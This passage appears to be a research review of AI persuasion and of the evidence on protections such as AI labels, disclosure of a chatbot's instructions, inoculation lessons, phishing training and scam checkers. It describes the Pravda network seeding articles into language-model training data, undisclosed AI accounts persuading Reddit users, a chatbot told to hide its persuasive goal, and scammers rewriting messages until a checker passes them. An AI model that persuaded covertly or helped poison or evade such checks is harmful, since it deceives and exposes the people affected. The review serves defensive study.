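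Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the cost and speed of human labour limited the Russian operation of 2016, and that AI could remove those limits. If AI had increased the number of Russian posts the average Twitter user received from four a day to 40, they would have made up about 22% of the combined total from Russian accounts, news media and politicians, instead of 3%. But if most of the extra posts had gone to the same strong Republicans, they would have changed few votes. A swarm of AI agents would also have to reach different people, and Schroeder and colleagues think it could do this by mapping social networks and joining selected communities.

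Fake crowds can also influence chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. This design suggests that the network's purpose is to get the articles into the data that companies use to train language models. If this works, a chatbot could repeat a claim that readers would ignore on an unknown website, and make it seem authoritative. The network's design doesn't show how often this happens.

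According to the paper, these harms would probably occur mainly where platforms reward engagement and do little to verify who is posting, and people may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news. The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit resembled one part of what the paper describes. They changed some minds, but on a forum where users had asked for counter-arguments.

### More influence per contact, fewer contacts

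There is a good case that people are about to overestimate AI persuasion, as they did social media manipulation. Many believed that personality profiles and Russian accounts had swung elections, but the evidence turned out to be much weaker than the headlines suggested. Chatbot experiments could mislead in the same way, because participants are paid to concentrate and nobody argues for the other side. Companies that sell AI persuasion will have the same reason to exaggerate that Cambridge Analytica had.

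However, the chatbot experiments found larger effects than the social media studies did. Tests of single cues on social media found small effects even under good conditions, so it is not surprising that these were hard to detect in an election. In the large chatbot experiments, a single conversation moved opinions by around 10 points out of 100. Even if most of that effect disappeared outside a study, the rest could exceed the effect of a typical advertisement.

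Part of the difference between the social media and chatbot results comes from whom researchers count. The voting experiment included everyone Facebook showed the message to, even people who never read it or had already voted. Chatbot experiments include only people who agreed to talk to one. A fairer comparison would randomly invite some voters to talk to a chatbot, put the same claims in other voters' feeds, and later survey everyone in both groups, including those who ignored the invitation or the posts.

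That experiment should run for weeks, because a feed can make up for weak contacts by repeating them. Suppose each contact moves someone by $e$ points and a fraction $k$ of the accumulated effect survives until the next contact. If the effects simply add up, the total eventually levels off at

$$\frac{e}{1-k}$$

If a daily post moved someone's opinion by 0.1 points (a hypothetical figure) and 97% of the effect remained from one day to the next, the total shift would level off at about 3.3 points. At the same rate of fading, a single conversation that moved them by 9.4 points would leave a shift of about 3.8 points after a month. This rate roughly matches what the chatbot experiments found after one month.

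The effects of real posts probably add up less neatly. The people who saw the most posts from the Russian accounts showed no detectable shift in opinion over months, perhaps because they already agreed or because other posts influenced them in other directions. The effects of repeated chatbot conversations may not add up either. Most opinion experiments tested only one conversation, so they provide little evidence about people who consult the same assistant every day.

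Reach also depends on who is trying to persuade. Facebook could run the voting and emotion experiments on huge numbers of people because they were already its users. The Russian operatives and Cambridge Analytica had to find or buy an audience, and a propagandist with a persuasive chatbot has the same problem. A company that slants a popular assistant already has an audience, whose members start the conversations themselves and come back with new questions.

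## Trials of warnings, labels, training and other protections

People who consult a popular assistant already know they are talking to an AI, so an AI label may do little to protect them. A label could matter more when people can't tell who wrote a message. A protection helps only if it corrects a mistake people are making, so trials of protections also give indirect evidence about the biases.

### Labels that identify an AI

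Theories of how people respond to machines differ on whether an "AI-generated" label should make a message more or less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

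The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not simply missed it. But few people have firm opinions on these policies, and the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsements, which may be equally convincing whoever presents them.

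The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports mixed results from other experiments. In one, people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. In another, people rated an adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

### Disclosing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that used facts to argue for a policy. Everyone read that the chat came from "a campaign promoting this policy". One group also saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. Another saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which named the position it would argue for and directed it to persuade with facts and hide its goal.

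Agreement rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the instructions. The label gave people little new information, because 98% to 99% of those in every group knew they were talking to an AI. People who had read the instructions argued back more and wrote slightly more messages, so they did not resist by ending the conversation early.

The disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, which suggests that people normally don't allow enough for how a persuasive chatbot selects its facts. However, everyone already knew that a campaign was behind the chat, and the instruction to hide the goal may have made people doubt the chatbot's honesty as well as its balance. Researchers could separate these doubts by showing one group only the chatbot's position and method, and another group the instruction to hide its goal as well.

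Warnings also seem to work better when they specify which way an AI leans. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions. The researchers first told some of the 2,144 participants that its training data favoured the opposing political party. The strongest warning, which added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party, reduced the correction's effect by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). Both warnings that named a party reduced persuasion significantly more than one that mentioned bias without naming a party.

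This may help explain why warnings failed in the Cornell writing experiments. A general warning doesn't identify a particular claim to resist. People also see writing suggestions while they are busy composing a sentence, so they have less chance to object than they would in a conversation.

Warnings can also protect false beliefs, as these did. Among people who held their misconception strongly, 34% of those who saw no warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. A scammer could use the same technique by telling a victim that the bank's fraud warnings serve only the bank.

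Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the instructions made people more willing to penalise the campaign, so campaigns have little reason to disclose them voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act does not generally require this disclosure. Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but this duty does not cover what the system is meant to achieve.

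Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. An AI that talks pensioners out of their savings would probably violate Article 5, but fraud was already illegal, and criminals will ignore both laws. The ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that argues for a tax with carefully selected true facts.

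### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Inoculation, also called prebunking, teaches people about a manipulative tactic before they meet it, usually with a weakened example. Lessons may cover emotional language, false authority or social proof. Afterward, people may reject more falsehoods either because they are better at telling true from false or because they doubt everything.

*Helping people spot misinformation* (Stafford) describes two studies of inoculation that found only a general increase in doubt. Supporters of inoculation then reanalysed 33 of their own experiments, with 37,025 participants. Their paper, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reports that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable information from misinformation without making them more suspicious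 overall. The larger body of evidence therefore favours a real gain in skill, though independent teams should test it further.

The benefit of a lesson fades with time. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) compared people who received a lesson with people who did not. The table shows the benefit, in standard deviations, of a text about one false claim (that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming) and of a game about six general tactics.

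| Time since the lesson | Text | Game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediately afterwards | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 8 or 9 days | 0.38 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| 29 days | 0.28 | Not significant |

How much people remembered was the best predictor of how long the benefit lasted. People who reread the text after about a week had a benefit of 0.48 at 29 days, although the difference from a single reading could be due to chance.

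People can also learn to recognise a tactic without getting better at judging whether claims are true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies of 7,286 people in which lessons on emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it. The lessons helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. This makes sense because a true report of a flood can be as frightening as an invented one.

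Guo, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026). They taught some of their 749 American participants about 13 groups of persuasion tactics, and reminded them that using such a tactic does not make a claim false. Participants then rated how believable they found true claims and AI-written false claims, on a scale from 1 to 7.

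The lesson widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be due to chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims people found unfamiliar (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80), but by only 0.04 points for familiar ones. Belief in true claims did not fall. Tactics may therefore be most useful as evidence when people know little else about a claim.

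The researchers chose the tactics by analysing 214,646 fact-checked claims that were misinformation. About 65% of these claims appealed to authority, but noticing such an appeal helps people spot misinformation only if true claims appeal to authority less often, which the analysis does not show.

### Lessons about scams

Anti-scam training can also make people reject genuine messages. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a 15-minute mobile game in a trial with 3,000 people in India. Players faced scams that used authority, social proof, urgency and escalating requests, and the game then explained each tactic. Afterwards, they spotted more scams in a test than people who had watched awareness videos or played an unrelated game. They also distrusted genuine offers, such as cashback rewards, more often.

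After 21 days, the extra distrust had disappeared, but players were still better at spotting scams. However, the researchers retested only the players and the people who had watched the videos, so they had no untaught group for comparison. The game and the test also drew on the same 31 victims' stories, so players might do less well against a scam unlike any of those.

*Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) found that common tips on phone scams did not significantly improve Kenyans' ability to tell scams from genuine messages. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) found that timely anti-fraud lessons increased trust in digital financial services among very small businesses in Nigeria, rather than undermining it.

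Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*, had more success with short online lessons about investment fraud. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* reports that people who had seen a video or text showed less interest in fraudulent investments than people who had no lesson. The benefit lasted at least three months after a reminder, so a bank that teaches its customers about fraud only once should not expect much. The experiment also measured interest in sample investments, whereas a real scammer would have weeks to answer the customer's doubts.

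### Phishing training at work

Trials of workplace training measure what people do in their own inboxes. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Employees received a fake phishing email each month. Those who clicked the link saw a training page, or an error message if they were in the control group.

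On average, the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The topic of the email made a much larger difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Employees who had recently taken their annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

Across the ten emails, the average click rate was about 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the training groups. If an attacker needs only one click and sends an email to 20 people who respond independently, the probability of success is

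$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

where $p$ is the click rate. Training reduces this probability only from about 95% to 92%. An organisation would therefore do better to ensure that a single click cannot cause a disaster.

Employees saw the training only if they clicked on an email, and more than half of the visits to the training page lasted less than ten seconds. The trial therefore mainly tested whether offering training this way helps, and a good lesson could still help someone who reads it. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but that may be because careful people are more likely to finish a lesson.

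The small benefit may come from the reminder more than the teaching. Ho and colleagues report that in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training worked no better than emails that warned of consequences for failing future tests. This fits truth-default theory, since a reminder can prompt suspicion even if it teaches nothing. Training pages can also backfire. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the participants were eligible to see one after clicking on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on at least two of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

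### Delays and the cost of false alarms

Delays and call-back rules can protect people from authority bias and urgency even when they have noticed nothing wrong. If a company always phones a supplier on a known number before changing the supplier's bank details, a fake email will fail however official it looks. An hour's delay on a payment to a new account gives a frightened grandparent time to phone the grandson who is supposedly in jail.

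A delay should help much less in a romance-baiting scam, because someone who has trusted a partner for three months will probably still trust them tomorrow. Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, cite cases in which bank employees could not talk customers out of sending money to probable fraudsters. Sunk cost may be one reason. Roy and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found a lack of rigorous evaluations of real-world fraud prevention, so banks need trials of these measures.

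Trials of payment warnings should count the genuine payments that customers abandon. In a hypothetical example, a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 go to fraudsters. A new warning stops half of the fraudulent payments but also deters 5% of the genuine ones. It therefore prevents 50 frauds and deters 49,995 genuine payments, or about 1,000 for each fraud prevented.

Let $f$ be the share of payments that are fraudulent, $L$ the average loss to a fraud, and $C$ the average cost of deterring a genuine payment. The warning is worthwhile if

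$$0.5fL>0.05(1-f)C$$

If the average fraud costs £1,000, the warning is worthwhile only when deterring a genuine payment costs less than about £1. A customer who pays the next day may lose less than that, but one who misses a rent payment could lose much more.

The bank can do better by showing the warning only on payments that its software flags. Suppose the software flags 1,000 payments, including 50 of the 100 frauds. If the warning works equally well on these payments, it stops 25 frauds and deters about 48 genuine payments. The warning is then worthwhile if deterring a genuine payment costs less than about £526. The bank misses the other 50 frauds, but customers rarely see the warning, so they may be more likely to read it.

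A bank could test warnings and delays by randomly assigning flagged payments to one of them or to the usual process. It should then follow customers for several weeks, because some victims will send the money later or through another bank.

### Answering before the AI does

An assistant could ask users for their answer before showing its own. This might counter automation bias and the "cognitive surrender" that Shaw and Nave described, because users would have to think about the question first. It would also use commitment, since people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given.

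People can still be influenced after they commit to an answer. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed.

The 32.7% does not show how much the commitment helped. To measure that, researchers would have to show a randomly chosen half of the participants the AI's answer first. They should also include an accurate AI, because people who stick to their own answers will reject good advice as well as bad.

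### AI that checks for scams

AI can also help people check a suspicious message. Tan and colleagues built a system in which a language model plays the scammer and predicts what the other person in a chat will say next. Only the user sees the prediction and a score for how likely the conversation is to be a scam. If the stranger's next message closely matches the prediction, the user has a concrete reason to be suspicious. The system made people better at detecting scams, especially fake job offers, but the people most at risk were often the least receptive to its help.

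Teaching an AI checker about tactics can make it doubt true claims, as it can with people. Guo and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini their lesson, which includes a reminder that tactics do not make a claim false, and asked it to judge claims about events after its training. With the lesson, the model rated a random true claim above a random false one about 81% of the time, up from about 68% without it. But when they taught Gemini 2.5 Flash about the tactics without the reminder, it became worse at separating true from false claims because it rated true ones as less believable. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better.

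Users may also trust a checker for poor reasons. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people saw an AI fact-checker described as 97% accurate as less biased when the description also called it industry-leading. A fraudster could call a fake scam checker industry-leading to exploit authority bias in people who are trying to be careful.

*AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more often when the warnings interrupted another task. A checker that interrupts people while they are writing a reply may therefore work less well than one that waits for a pause, as long as the warning still comes before they send any money.

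Even an accurate scam checker may lead people to look less carefully. Suppose a user working alone catches 70% of scams and a checker catches 90%, and each misses scams independently of the other. Together they catch 97% if the user stays alert. A user who relies entirely on the checker catches 90%, which is still much better than 70%. But scammers can run their messages through a popular checker and rewrite them until they pass. If this cut the checker's success rate to 50%, a user who relied entirely on it would catch fewer scams than with no checker.
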